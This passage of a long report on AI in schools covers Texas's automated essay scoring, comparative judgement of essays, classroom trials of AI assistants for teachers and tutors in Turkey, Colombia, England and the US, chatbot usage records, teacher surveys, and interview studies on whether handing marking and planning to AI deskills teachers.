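Training new scorers might not take long. According to the Texas Education Agency, scorers study sample answers to a particular question, practise on others and must pass a test before they score real ones. Much of their skill is specific to that question, so they had to relearn part of the job each year even before the state adopted its scoring engine. The state also still has people score every answer on its Spanish-language exams. It would probably be harder to replace the supervisors, the experts who settle disagreements, and the educators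 who meet to decide what score each sample answer deserves. Most of those educators presumably learned what good writing looks like at each age by reading their own pupils' work. If classroom teachers stopped marking, the state could eventually run short of people to set the standard its engine copies.

The engine depends on human scorers every year. A few days after the spring 2024 exams ended, its makers retrained it on scores people had just given to a random sample of that spring's answers, then rescored everything with the new version. If those scorers had become less accurate, the engine would have reproduced their mistakes, and its agreement with them could have stayed just as high.

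The remaining scorers may get better practice than their predecessors did. By the agency's counts, about 58% of the answers they scored in 2024 reached them because the engine had low confidence, and another 8% because the answer or its score was unusual. Difficult cases can teach more than easy ones if scorers find out when they were wrong. A second person reads a quarter of the short answers that go to people and all of the essays, which gives supervisors a chance to point out errors. The other third of the scorers' work was a random sample, so they still see ordinary answers and keep their sense of what is typical.

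Texas could check whether its scorers are losing skill by mixing a few hundred old answers, with scores that experts have agreed on, into each year's work without telling the scorers which they are. If the scorers' marks moved further from the agreed scores over the years, the state would know before it had to rely on them in an emergency. This kind of before-and-after test is missing for teachers.

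The state may soon need more human scoring. Texas Public Radio's *STAAR scores are out* (2026) reports that three shorter tests will replace the annual exam from the 2027–28 school year, and that each pupil's questions will depend on their earlier answers. Such tests usually need more questions, and the current kind of scoring engine needs a set of human-scored answers for each question that takes a written answer. An LLM that could score answers to a new question from its rubric would avoid that expense, but the UK results are a reason to check its scores against human ones first.

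### Comparing essays instead of marking them

Another way to keep some human judging is to stop giving marks and compare essays instead. In comparative judgement, a method that grew out of work by the American psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s, a judge reads two essays and decides only which is better. Different judges compare many pairs, and a statistical model then places all the essays on one scale. A common version assumes that

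chance that essay A beats essay B = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−(a − b)))

where a and b are the two essays' positions on the scale. If A is one unit ahead, it should win about 73% of the time, and if it is two units ahead, about 88%. The software finds the positions that best fit all the decisions. Teachers can then attach marks to the scale by including a few essays whose marks they have already agreed.

No More Marking, the assessment company that argues against written comments, offers a system in which teachers and AI share these comparisons. Suppose each of the English teacher's 120 essays appears in ten comparisons. Each comparison involves two essays, so there are 600 comparisons in all. If AI makes 540 of them and she makes 60, the software can arrange her pairs so that she sees every essay once. At two minutes a pair, this takes her two hours instead of twenty.

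She decides without seeing the AI's choices, so her decisions also provide an independent check on them. If the AI judges the same 60 pairs and agrees with her on 80%, the true agreement rate is probably between about 70% and 90%. To tell whether that is good, she would need to know how often a colleague agrees with her, since people also disagree about essays of similar quality.

Comparing essays in pairs might reduce the compression that Corsi and colleagues found. A model that rarely gives any essay more than 68 can still pick the better of two essays, and an essay that wins every comparison will rank at the top. Comparisons wouldn't remove a shared preference for complex sentences, and earlier research cited by Corsi and colleagues found that LLMs acting as judges can also favour an answer for its length or position. Showing each pair in both orders corrects for position. The school could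 detect the other preferences by checking whether the AI usually chose the longer or more elaborate essay when it disagreed with teachers.

The teacher in this arrangement still practises one part of marking, recognising better work, but gets much less practice at working out why an essay went wrong, because she can often tell which of two essays is better without knowing what the weaker writer misunderstood. A minute per essay might be enough for her to notice that half the class has misread a scene, but probably only if she is looking for it.

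## Classroom trials in which teachers were given AI

Few classroom trials have tested whether AI tools leave pupils worse off, which can happen even when a tool marks well or saves a teacher hours. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* drew on a collection of more than 800 papers in October 2025 but called research on how AI affects pupils and educators "extremely limited". The main trials so far concern planning and tutoring rather than marking.

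### Lower motivation in Turkey

*Generative AI Can Harm Teaching* (Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, 2026) describes a randomized trial in a chain of private Turkish schools in spring 2025. It followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils over ten weeks. The researchers randomly assigned whole subject departments (85 across 14 schools), because colleagues often share materials. Some departments got an AI teaching assistant, some got it with regular reminders to use it, and the rest carried on as usual. The assistant used GPT-4o and drew on materials from the national curriculum. Teachers had an hour's training on the assistant, according to *The Classroom AI Reality Check*, an Australian policy newsletter.

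Pupils whose teachers had the AI assistant found their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their motivation was 0.11 standard deviations lower, and the decline was larger where teachers had already been using AI heavily. Average exam scores didn't change significantly. The exams were external, so teachers couldn't have influenced the scores by marking differently.

The effects on pupils varied with their teacher's performance, which the averages do not show. *Efficient ≠ Good*, Kirschner's critical essay on AI in teaching, reports that among pupils of lower-performing teachers, exam scores fell by 0.129 SD and confidence by 0.183 SD. Pupils of stronger teachers suffered no reliable harm and may have gained slightly.

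Sungu and colleagues see a principal-agent problem in these results, in which one person (the agent) works for another (the principal) who can't fully observe the work. A school employs a teacher so that pupils learn, but the head can't easily see how much thought went into a worksheet. Suppose the teacher can write a good one in 40 minutes or get a passable one from AI in five. Using AI saves her 35 minutes, but her pupils may learn less. AI also makes the difference harder to spot, because a worksheet that took no thought can look as polished as one written carefully.

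Usage records fit this account. About two-thirds of teachers' conversations with the assistant were requests for materials such as lecture notes, homework and exams. Only 16% were about instructional support, such as correcting misconceptions or adapting work for different pupils. The median conversation contained two prompts, although teachers may have edited the results later in another program.

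A teacher who accepts a first draft may think it is good. On average, teachers' beliefs about whether AI helps pupils learn did not change during the trial, so most probably didn't notice any harm or didn't blame AI for it. However, teachers who had previously used AI heavily became more pessimistic, and those who had used it lightly became more optimistic. If most teachers don't know that their lessons have become duller, showing them their pupils' ratings might be enough to improve the lessons. If they know but would rather save the time, schools would need to supervise lessons or reward results.

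### Other explanations for the Turkish results

Teachers without the assistant could use any other AI, so the trial didn't compare teaching with AI to teaching without it. Sungu says in FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* that this may have led the study to understate the risks. That is true if the other AI tools did similar harm. But the comparison group's access to AI also makes the result for heavy users harder to interpret. Heavy users in that group presumably kept using ChatGPT, so we would expect the assistant to make less difference among heavy users. Perhaps it led them to hand over much more of their work, or perhaps its materials were worse than what they had been getting elsewhere, in which case the finding is partly about one particular product.

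The researchers did not observe lessons or analyse the materials, so they can't say why motivation fell. Sungu told Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, that he suspects teachers lost their "personal voice". The materials might also have been too long or too hard, or pupils might have lost interest because they recognised them as AI-made. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving classes the same AI-written lesson with and without the teacher's own examples.

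The researchers also inferred which teachers were weaker by comparing their pupils' results before the trial with those of colleagues' pupils in the same department. With 193 teachers in 85 departments, a typical department had only two or three. A "lower-performing" teacher could therefore be a good teacher with an even better colleague, or one assigned the weakest class. The fall in exam scores could still be an effect of the assistant, because the researchers divided the teachers using results from before the trial. But it doesn't show whether AI did harm because the teacher was weak or because the pupils were.

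The pupils' level may have mattered. *Teachers’ use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time*, by Poet and Aston, reports that English teachers who used ChatGPT found its normal style too dense for many younger secondary pupils. Such material would do the most harm in a class that was already behind. If so, the remedy would be to ask for simpler text, which is much easier than improving someone's teaching.

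Many pupils also scored close to the maximum, so the exams could have missed gains among the strongest pupils, who had almost no room to improve. The researchers had not measured motivation before the trial. Random assignment makes a large initial difference in motivation unlikely, but with only 85 departments, one as small as 0.11 SD could easily arise by chance.

Even with these doubts, the trial is the best evidence so far that giving teachers a general AI assistant and an hour's training can make lessons worse. Sungu also worked on Bastani and colleagues' study of Turkish pupils using GPT-4, and he thinks the teachers and the pupils both used AI to replace work they should have done themselves.

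### A planning tool with training in Bogotá

A trial in Bogotá, Colombia, had more encouraging results. Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales (2026), in *Complementing Teachers*, studied ShaIA, an AI tool that helps maths teachers plan lessons for mixed-ability classes. Before ShaIA writes anything, the teacher describes her class. The tool lists 35 factors that can affect how pupils learn maths, and she picks the 10 to 15 that matter most for her pupils. She then chooses teaching strategies for each factor, and ShaIA builds them into its lesson plans and activities.

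Teachers also got far more training than in Turkey. The programme offered an in-person opening session, three workshops, four school visits and three webinars. It cost about $1,096 per teacher, and roughly three-quarters of that paid for support rather than software.

In the preliminary results from June 2026, the estimated gain in maths was 0.2 to 0.4 SD after about three months, which is large by Kraft's benchmarks. But two problems during the trial make these figures very uncertain.

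First, some schools didn't follow their random assignment. The researchers had sorted 158 schools into 52 blocks of similar schools and randomized within each block. Some schools assigned the tool turned it down, and a few control schools received it. Schools that accepted the tool may have had more energetic heads or keener teachers, so their pupils might have improved without it. In blocks containing 90 of the schools, every school kept its original assignment.

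The second problem was the choice of schools for the test in November 2025. The school year was about to end, and the testers reached only the 29 schools where they could arrange a visit, 15 with the tool and 14 without. Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales found that these schools resembled the others on most recorded characteristics, such as size and earlier exam results. But a school where the programme was going badly may have been less willing to let the testers in, and comparing those characteristics would not reveal this.

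The estimates depend heavily on which schools are compared. The last column of the table gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the tool had no effect, calculated with a method suited to small numbers of schools.

| Comparison | Estimated effect on maths scores | Probability if there were no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 28 schools, leaving out blocks where a control school got the tool | 0.21 SD | 6% |
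| 20 schools, only blocks where the assignment survived | 0.13 SD | 31% |
| The 28 schools, compared within blocks | 0.52 SD | 12% |
| The 20 schools, compared within blocks | 0.78 SD | 33% |

Pupils in the treated schools were already 0.11 SD ahead in the August test, and subtracting this from 0.52 gives about 0.4, the top of the published range. Only four blocks had both treated and untreated schools among the 29 tested, so the within-block comparison, normally the most trustworthy method, uses eight schools. The 0.78 estimate comes almost entirely from one pair of schools, where a new head of maths could have made as much difference as the tool. Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales call 0.78 implausibly large and prefer the estimate of about 0.2.

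The estimated gain of 0.13 SD deserves more attention than it has received, because it comes from the blocks where everyone kept to the original assignment. Its margin of error runs from a loss of about 0.1 SD to a gain of nearly 0.4 SD, so it is consistent with either a substantial benefit or no benefit.

It is also unclear how the tool could have worked so fast. About three-quarters of the treated teachers used it at least once, and those who did used it nine times on average. *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Teachers Close Learning Gaps in Bogotá?*, a report by IPA, the organisation evaluating the trial, found that teachers' reported planning time and teaching methods hardly changed, although they now thought AI more useful. The gains were concentrated in probability and statistics and in problem-solving, with little sign of improvement elsewhere. If the gains are real, they could have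 come from the workshops as much as from the AI, since no group of teachers got one without the other.

A final round of tests should settle some of this. The researchers planned to test about 6,000 pupils by the end of the 2026 school year, in 69 schools chosen at random rather than wherever testers could go. IPA promised in *Can an AI Teaching Assistant Improve Student Learning?* that results would come in late 2026, but none appear to have been published by early December.

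### Time saved in England

*ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) measured how much time teachers saved with ChatGPT, which was not the main focus of either trial above. It involved 259 science teachers in 68 English secondary schools. For ten weeks in summer 2024, teachers in half the schools used ChatGPT, with an online guide, to prepare lessons for pupils aged 11 to 13. The other teachers agreed not to use generative AI for these lessons, so this trial, unlike the Turkish one, compared planning with and without AI.

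Teachers recorded their preparation time in a weekly diary. In the last five weeks, those with ChatGPT averaged 56.2 minutes a week and the others 81.5, a saving of 25.3 minutes, or 31%. *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, a summary by the Education Endowment Foundation, the charity that co-funded the trial, gives this result a high security rating.

The saving is surprisingly large given how little teachers used the tool. They used ChatGPT for about a third of these lessons, usually for a single activity such as a quiz. If they normally spent the same time preparing every lesson, that third would have taken about 27 minutes a week, so saving 25 minutes would mean cutting preparation for those lessons by over 90%. One explanation is that some lessons take much longer to prepare than others. Most teachers already had materials for some lessons, so they may have used ChatGPT for the few that needed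 substantial work. Teachers also knew which group they were in, and those with ChatGPT may have recorded slightly less time than they spent.

To check quality, the researchers asked a panel of science teachers to rank samples of the two groups' lesson materials. The panel, which didn't know what the project was about, ranked them about equally. NFER's *Using ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, a summary by the evaluators, warns that fewer teachers than expected sent materials in, and that those who did probably sent their best. A teacher who used an AI-generated quiz without reading it would be unlikely to submit it.

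This result doesn't contradict the Turkish one, because the panel judged materials on paper while the Turkish pupils judged whole courses. A worksheet can be accurate and well organised and still bore a particular class, and the English researchers collected no test scores or ratings from pupils. The English teachers also used AI for small parts of lessons and did most of the planning themselves.

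Teachers in both countries rarely asked the AI to improve its first answer. In England, teachers who were less confident in their subject saved more time. Poet and Aston point out that checking AI material for errors may be more work for these teachers. The diaries can't show whether they saved the extra time because the AI gave them explanations they would otherwise have had to look up, or because they skipped the checks.

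Sungu uses AI to make games and polls for his university classes, and says it doesn't save him any time. The first output looks great, but the examples and numbers often don't make sense until he has worked on them. His experience is compatible with the English result if he is making more ambitious things or checking them more carefully.

### Advice for tutors during a lesson

*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes an American trial of an AI tool for tutors. The researchers worked with FEV Tutor, a company whose tutors taught maths to schoolchildren by typed chat. When a pupil makes a mistake, the tutor can press a button, and the tool sends the lesson topic and the last ten messages to GPT-4, with names removed. It also sends instructions that the researchers based on how experienced teachers reason aloud about pupils' mistakes. The tutor then sees three possible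 replies, each using a different strategy. She can send one, edit it, ask for another version or switch to a different strategy, such as giving a simpler problem.

Wang and colleagues randomly gave the tool to 388 of 783 tutors for about seven weeks in spring 2024. The 1,013 pupils were mostly from low-income families and were behind in maths. At the end of a session, each pupil could take a short test called an exit ticket. Pupils passed it in 66% of sessions when their tutor had the tool and in 62% when the tutor didn't.

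| Tutors | Passed without the tool | Passed with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62% | 66% |
| Lowest-rated third | 56% | 65% |
| Least experienced third | 61% | 68% |

The company had rated its tutors by observing a sample of their sessions, a more direct measure of teaching than the Turkish researchers had. The lowest-rated tutors did about as well with the tool as the highest-rated tutors did without it. The tool cost roughly $20 per tutor a year.

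Tutors with the tool had about 10% higher odds of asking pupils to explain their reasoning and about 10% lower odds of offering vague praise. Tutors send about 57 messages a session and ask for explanations in about 3% of them, so the higher odds mean roughly one extra request every six sessions. The tool produced one extra pass in every 25 sessions. A few well-timed questions could therefore account for much of the gain, though clearer explanations may also have helped.

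The tool had no significant effect on year-end maths test scores, the outcome the researchers had originally planned to study. Pupils kept switching between tutors with and without the tool, so the trial had little chance of detecting an effect. Wang and colleagues used the link between exit tickets and test scores in an earlier year to estimate that a full year with the tool would raise scores by 0.024 SD. That is small by Kraft's standards, but the tool might still be worth buying at $20 per tutor.

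### Finished material and advice

Weaker teachers' pupils lost the most in Turkey, while weaker tutors' pupils gained the most in the United States. The difference between the tools could explain this. Teachers mostly used the Turkish assistant to make handouts. A teacher can ask for a worksheet on fractions without thinking about any particular pupil, and may not learn whether it worked until she marks it. A tutor using Tutor CoPilot has just seen a child make a mistake. She has to choose among several replies, and the child's next message shows her whether she chose well.

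The two trials also differ, however, in what the AI had to improve on and when pupils were tested. FEV's tutors often sent scripted replies such as "Please try again", which an AI could easily improve on, whereas the Turkish teachers were replacing their own lessons. The American pupils took their test within minutes, while the Turkish pupils took theirs at the end of the course. Neither trial found a significant average effect on longer-term tests.

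Finished material can also help weaker teachers, as ready-made maths lessons did in Jackson and Makarin's experiment. People who had thought hard about how to teach the topic designed those lessons. The Bogotá tool also writes complete lesson plans, but only after the teacher has described her class. Finished material may therefore be safest for weaker teachers when an expert has designed it, or when the tool makes them think about their pupils first.

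Teachers don't always choose the kind of help that would do the most good. They seldom used the Turkish assistant's options for addressing misconceptions and adapting work to different pupils. Tutor CoPilot didn't produce materials to hand out, so tutors couldn't choose those instead. A school that buys a tool offering both kinds of help should probably expect its teachers to use it mainly for materials.

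*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes an exploratory trial with 165 pupils in five UK secondary schools. Google's LearnLM wrote messages to pupils, and human tutors approved or revised them. The researchers had the impression that tutors could comfortably handle more work this way, but a tutor who mostly approves messages gets little practice in writing them.

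A fairer comparison would use the same AI model for both kinds of help. One group of teachers would get finished lessons from it, another would write their own drafts and get its comments on them, and a third would plan without it. If the second group's pupils did best, the likely reason would be how the teachers used the AI.

### Worse lessons without lost skill

None of the four main trials tested teachers after taking the tool away. The Turkish exams were held at the end of the period when teachers had the assistant, the English researchers measured planning while teachers were using ChatGPT, and the Bogotá teachers kept their tool into 2026. In the small Iranian experiment, teachers planned without ChatGPT at the end, but only after a course that trained them to plan well.

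The Turkish results are not evidence of deskilling, even if the assistant did make lessons worse, because a teacher who hands out a dull AI worksheet may still be able to write a better one. Kirschner argues that preparing a lesson is how teachers come to understand the content and the pupils they are about to teach. If he is right, a teacher who skips the preparation will also explain things less well that week and be slower to see why a pupil is confused. But she would only be underprepared for that lesson, and she could avoid the problem next time by planning the lesson herself. She would be deskilled only if, after months of relying on the assistant, she could no longer plan a good lesson when she tried.

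Tutor CoPilot might have improved its users' skills. A tutor who has read fifty good replies to common mistakes may start to write similar replies without help, or she may come to rely on the tool. Wang and colleagues believe the tool builds tutors' skills, but leave how well tutors retain them to future research.

One estimate from the trial is that using the tool, rather than merely having access to it, raised students' chance of passing by 14 percentage points. Since having access to it raised the chance by 4 points, tutors must have used it in somewhat under a third of sessions. But the estimate assumes that the tool made no difference in the other sessions. If tutors learned from it, they would have taught better in those sessions too, and the true effect of using it would be below 14 points.

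FEV Tutor could have switched Tutor CoPilot off for a random half of the tutors who had it and checked whether they still asked pupils to explain their reasoning. The company already had randomly chosen groups and a record of every message, and the researchers had software that could recognise good teaching strategies in the messages. J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States* reports that the company instead put the tool into all its sessions after the study. FEV Tutor was no longer operating by January 2025.

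*The Impacts of AI Tools for Instruction on Learning* (Biehl, 2026) describes a much larger trial, due to run until January 2027, that covers maths teachers in 400 schools in the Dominican Republic. It offers three AI platforms with training and ongoing support, and will measure pupils' exam results and how teachers teach and spend their time. The trial may also give researchers another chance to test for deskilling. If the education ministry afterwards withdrew the platforms from a random half of the schools that had them, researchers could ask those teachers to plan a lesson unaided, straight away and again a term later, and compare their plans with those of teachers who had never had the tools.

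## Usage records, surveys and interviews on what teachers hand over

In the classroom trials, researchers chose which AI to give teachers, but most teachers pick their own tools and decide which tasks to hand over. The companies that run chatbots can see some of those decisions in their records of the conversations.

### Records from chatbots

In August 2025 Anthropic published an analysis of about 74,000 conversations with its AI model Claude from that May and June. Its software selected conversations that came from accounts with university email addresses and were about tasks typical of educators, such as writing a syllabus or grading an assignment. Of these, 57% were about developing a curriculum, 13% about academic research and 7% about assessing students.

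The software also distinguished automation, meaning handing over a task, from augmentation. Automation made up 48.9% of conversations in the category that covers grading and student records, and 22.6% in classroom teaching, which includes writing practice problems. Only managing finances and fundraising had a higher automation share than grading, at 65%.

Anthropic also surveyed 22 early adopters of AI on the staff of Northeastern University in Boston, who rated grading as the task AI did worst. One lecturer had tried having an LLM grade papers and found the results not good enough, and also thought it would be wrong because students "are not paying tuition for the LLM's time". The 22 weren't necessarily among the people whose conversations Anthropic analysed, so the lecturers who hand over grading may have a higher opinion of AI's marks.

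If the grading category and the 7% cover roughly the same conversations, people handed over grading in about 2,500 of the 74,000. Some of them may not have been lecturers, since students have university email addresses too. When a student pastes in her essay with the rubric and asks what mark it would get, her request looks much like a lecturer's. The filter also kept only about 1.5% of conversations from these accounts, so the 57% is a share of the tasks that software could easily recognise as an educator's. Lecturers' other uses of AI could look quite different.

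For deskilling, the bigger problem is that a conversation doesn't show what the lecturer did before or after it. A lecturer who has already marked an essay may paste it in for a second opinion, read the reply and leave. That looks like automation, even though she is still practising marking. Another may spend twenty minutes discussing essays she has never read, which looks like augmentation but gives her no practice. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know how far Claude's answers influenced final grades.

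Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how people see teachers' use of AI. In 2026 it began offering US schoolteachers a free version of Claude, and it says it wants to protect their time with students. But it called its own figure for grading "concerning", which does not help it promote AI marking.

The new version can also repeat a task on a schedule. A teacher can ask it to review her pupils' short end-of-lesson answers every afternoon and adapt the next day's plan. Counting conversations would miss most of this work, because she gives the instruction only once. She might also stop reading the answers, and would then no longer see for herself what the class had misunderstood.

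Records from schools contain less about marking. *How Highly Active K-12 Educators Are Using MagicSchool* (2026), by Stanford University's SCALE Initiative, covers about 87,000 US teachers on a platform with more than 80 AI tools. These teachers were the most active 5% of its users, although visiting on 52 days in two and a half years was enough to qualify. A general chatbot accounted for about 18% of their conversations. Many of the other popular tools were for routine jobs, such as rewriting a text or drafting an email.

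Teachers of older pupils used the feedback and assessment tools more. That category combines commenting on pupils' work with writing quizzes, so it can't show how many teachers had given up marking. The writing feedback tool requires a description of the assignment, the pupil's year group and the pupil's work. The rubric is optional, so a teacher can get comments without deciding what standard the essay should meet.

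A Stanford study analysed more than 150,000 messages that teachers sent on another platform. SchoolAI's own summary, *Stanford study analyzes 150,000+ teacher prompts*, reports that just over half the messages asked AI to produce something, such as a lesson plan or feedback, and another 31% asked for information or advice. Teachers sent an average of about ten messages per conversation, compared with a median of two in the Turkish trial. A few very long conversations can greatly raise an average, so teachers' habits may differ less than these figures suggest. *How K-12 Educators Use AI* (2025), a study of over 13,000 conversations on an open platform, also describes teachers adapting and evaluating AI's suggestions, so at least some do more than accept a first draft.

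Teachers may hand over more grading as they get used to AI. GovTech's *Stanford Study* reports that among 9,000 teachers on SchoolAI, heavier users favoured tools for planning and grading more, and chatbots for pupils less. But teachers who wanted help with grading may have been more likely to keep using SchoolAI.

### How many teachers use AI

Surveys disagree widely about how many teachers use AI at all.

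| Survey | Period | Who answered | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 2024 | Teachers, average across OECD countries | 36% |
| Center for Democracy and Technology | 2024–25 | US teachers | 85% |
| Gallup | 2024–25 | US public-school teachers | 60% |
| RAND | 2025 | US teachers of English, maths and science | 53% |
| Gallup | 2025–26 | US school educators | 59% |
| YouGov | June 2026 | UK teachers | About 80% |

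GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026) reports the 85% figure from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group. Gallup's figure for the same school year is 60%. The results probably differ in large part because the surveys asked different questions. Someone who tried a chatbot once may count as a user in one survey and not in another.

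Teachers' use of AI has grown since 2024, when RAND, an American research organisation, reported that 18% of teachers used it in their classrooms. Use may now be levelling off in the United States. Gallup's latest figure is 59%, almost the same as the year before, although Gallup surveyed a slightly different group (Brenan, 2026, *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*). In the UK, the share of teachers who use AI regularly doubled in a year.

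Most of these figures don't distinguish a teacher who asks AI for one quiz a term from one who has it mark every essay. The OECD also asked teachers who used AI what they used it for. About two-thirds had used it to plan lessons or activities, but only about a quarter had used it to assess or mark pupils' work. If that hasn't changed, most teachers who use AI still get practice at marking.

### Where the saved time goes

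Gallup's best-known figure is that US teachers who used AI at least weekly in 2024–25 estimated that it saved them an average of 5.9 hours a week (Walton Family Foundation, *The AI Dividend*, 2025). The foundation, which paid for the survey, describes this as six weeks over a school year, which is correct if a working week is about 37 hours. Teachers in the foundation's earlier research said they worked 50 hours a week, which would reduce the saving to about four and a half weeks.

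Only 32% of teachers used AI weekly, so the average saving across all teachers was probably much smaller. If the other 68% saved nothing, the average was 1.9 hours. The estimates also depend on teachers knowing how long a task would have taken without AI, and a few very large answers can raise the average. Diaries are more reliable, but those in the English trial covered only some science lessons, so its saving of 25 minutes a week isn't a fair test of Gallup's number.

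Whether the saving helps or harms relationships depends partly on whether teachers spend any of it with their pupils.

Gallup's 2026 survey, described in Utecht (2026), *Teachers Using AI Got Time Back. Now Protect It*, comes closest to measuring this. Among educators who used AI, 13% said it gave them a lot more time for the work that mattered most to them, 51% said somewhat more, 29% noticed no effect, and 7% said it left them with less time. Many of those who gained time probably meant time with pupils. In the same survey, 85% of educators said that helping a student through something difficult made them feel they mattered a great deal, while 9% said the same of paperwork.

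Still, each teacher decided what "matters most" meant, and one who loves designing lessons could have spent the time on that. It is also a little surprising that so few chose "a lot more time" if regular users really save six hours a week. They may save less time than they estimate, or spend much of it on other things.

A YouGov poll of 1,033 British teachers, reported by Kenney (2026) in *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'*, asked more directly about hours. According to Illingworth (2026), in *The Hour AI Gave Back, and Who Took It*, 51% of the teachers using AI said it had reduced their workload, but only 35% worked fewer hours as a result, while 55% worked the same hours and 4% worked more. At least 16% of users therefore felt that their workload had fallen without working fewer hours.

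TechRadar's *Teachers are getting more comfortable using AI* concludes that the freed time goes into other work. If so, that work could include giving pupils more attention, but some teachers may instead be doing the same job at a less frantic pace. The poll's modest result on hours is more believable because BETT, a trade show for companies that sell technology to schools, commissioned it.

About a third of these teachers got some of the time back for themselves. This could matter a great deal when the time comes from marking. In their interview study of AI feedback, Lewis Doyle, Jakcsiova and two colleagues cite research by Jerrim and Sims, which found that one extra hour of marking a week was associated with a bigger drop in teachers' wellbeing than four extra hours of teaching. Teachers in England spend over six hours a week on marking, and 94% of those thinking of leaving the profession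 give workload as a major reason.

Rest can therefore also protect expertise. If an exhausted teacher with twenty years' experience resigns, her school loses all her skill at once. If AI drafted her comments, her skill might weaken a little, but she might stay, and her pupils and junior colleagues could be better off. None of these surveys followed teachers long enough to show how often this happens.

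### Teachers who report gains

For *Relief or displacement?*, Dangol and colleagues interviewed 22 teachers in spring 2025, in an American district that had encouraged them to try AI. One, with more than eleven years' experience, said the main benefit was work-life balance. She found teaching isolating and used AI as a partner to think with when she was exhausted. Another described 80-hour weeks in which grading and writing plans left her unable to teach as well as she could. She thought colleagues were wrong to assume that AI users put in no thought, because she used it to skip bureaucracy.

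Some also thought they were teaching better. A media teacher asked ChatGPT what was new in his subject, which helped when he had to learn an unfamiliar course quickly. An elementary teacher had pupils question a chatbot playing a historical figure they were researching. One of the Northeastern lecturers said AI could explain a concept in ways the lecturer had never thought of. A lecturer who remembers such an explanation can use it the next year without the tool.

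These accounts deserve as much weight as the reports of loss. Fortune (2025) found many teachers who said AI had made them better at their jobs, and a test of unassisted marking would miss the kind of gains they describe. But both groups of interviewees probably included more enthusiasts than a typical school does. The lecturers were early adopters, and Dangol and colleagues found their teachers through the district's director of educational technology. Even so, several were critical of AI, and one worried about her role: "If AI's doing all this work, then what am I doing?"

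Privacy rules may also keep some teachers in practice at grading. One of the 22 teachers removed names and drawings before pasting pupils' work into a chatbot, and said he would sometimes rather grade it himself. This small obstacle will disappear as schools approve tools that can handle pupils' records safely.

### What teachers keep for themselves

For *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026) interviewed 13 teachers in Punjab, Pakistan, along with four administrators and one student, between March and October 2026. They asked about a range of tasks and recorded how much of each one a teacher would leave to AI.

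| Task | Would accept an AI draft or more | Ideas or checking only | No AI | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson planning | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Marking quizzes | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Feedback to students | 6 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Encouragement and emotional support | 2 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Setting learning objectives | 0 | 10 | 1 | 2 |

Farooq and colleagues attribute most of this pattern to whether teachers can check the result. Teachers will hand over part of a task if they can compare the output with something outside the AI that defines a good answer, such as a textbook or a rubric. They can check a lesson's activities against the syllabus and the lesson's objectives. They set the objectives themselves because they use them to check the rest of the plan. For the same reason, teachers who were willing to let AI mark work wanted to give it the rubric first.

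This is almost the opposite of what Braverman feared, because these teachers keep the most important part of the planning and hand over much of the execution. If they really work this way, they are still practising some of their most important judgements.

Teachers need a lot of knowledge to check AI's work. One teacher asked AI for a twelve-question exam paper and found that only three or four questions matched the textbook. He could tell because he knew the textbook. Another tried twice to teach an unfamiliar topic with AI's help, but the lesson worked only after the teacher went back to the textbook. That teacher now reads the textbook before using AI. A beginner who has always let AI write the questions might not notice when most of them are off the syllabus.

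Checking also takes time, and the teachers with the largest classes had the least of it. A government-school teacher with classes of 50 to 70 students described losing a month of lessons to duties such as elections and polio campaigns. The teacher expected that colleagues who returned to such a backlog would stop asking whether using AI was good or bad. Private schools gave their teachers more help, including planning software and training.

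There is also reason to doubt that teachers check as carefully as they say. Farooq and colleagues didn't observe teachers at work. The Greek teachers in the experiment on wrong marks had a very clear standard, a checklist beside the pupil's answer, but when a mark was too harsh they still left nearly half of the error uncorrected. A rubric makes checking possible, but a tired teacher can still glance at it and accept the mark.

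Three government-school teachers refused to let AI mark even quizzes with an answer key. They thought pupils should see their teachers do the marking, and one expected pupils to regard AI marking as a shortcut. They didn't object on grounds of accuracy or doubt that they could check the marks, so better tools wouldn't change their minds.

### Fears of lost skill

In early 2024, Doyle, Jakcsiova and colleagues interviewed 12 teachers in England specifically about marking. Most had little experience with AI. Before the interviews, the researchers showed them a trial tool that commented on the spelling, punctuation, grammar and vocabulary of pupils aged eight or nine. The researchers also held group discussions with nine pupils aged 13 to 17.

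Several teachers raised deskilling. One feared that colleagues who relied on such a tool "would actually lose their professional judgement", and that new teachers who used nothing else would never develop it. Another pictured "a generation of lazy teachers". A third, who had more than 120 pupils in one year group alone, expected to become reliant on the tool if it worked well at first.

Others thought AI could improve their judgement. One teacher described a meeting of experienced colleagues who couldn't agree what level a piece of writing had reached, and thought AI might make such decisions more consistent. Another suggested it could help a teacher new to a year group learn what to expect from pupils of that age. Teachers could plausibly gain skill this way, provided the tool's standard is right and they compare it with their own.

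All of these are predictions. Most of the teachers had barely used AI for their work, so none could describe losing a skill because of it. Teachers who have used it for years wouldn't be much better at recognizing a loss. To notice that her marking has become less accurate, a teacher would need to compare it with a reliable standard, and her own sense of the standard may have shifted along with her marks. The Finnish accountants didn't know what they had forgotten until the tax agency started asking questions.

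Teachers who say their skill is intact could be mistaken in the same way, even if every teacher in a survey says so. Interviews are still useful for deciding what to test. These teachers worried most about beginners, which is a reason to start with trainees. They also worried about losing track of what pupils knew, which a test of marking accuracy alone would not detect.

### Pupils who want to be read

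People's own reports are the most direct evidence of trust and felt connection. A pupil who says she feels distant from her teacher does feel distant, even though she could be wrong about whether his marks are accurate.

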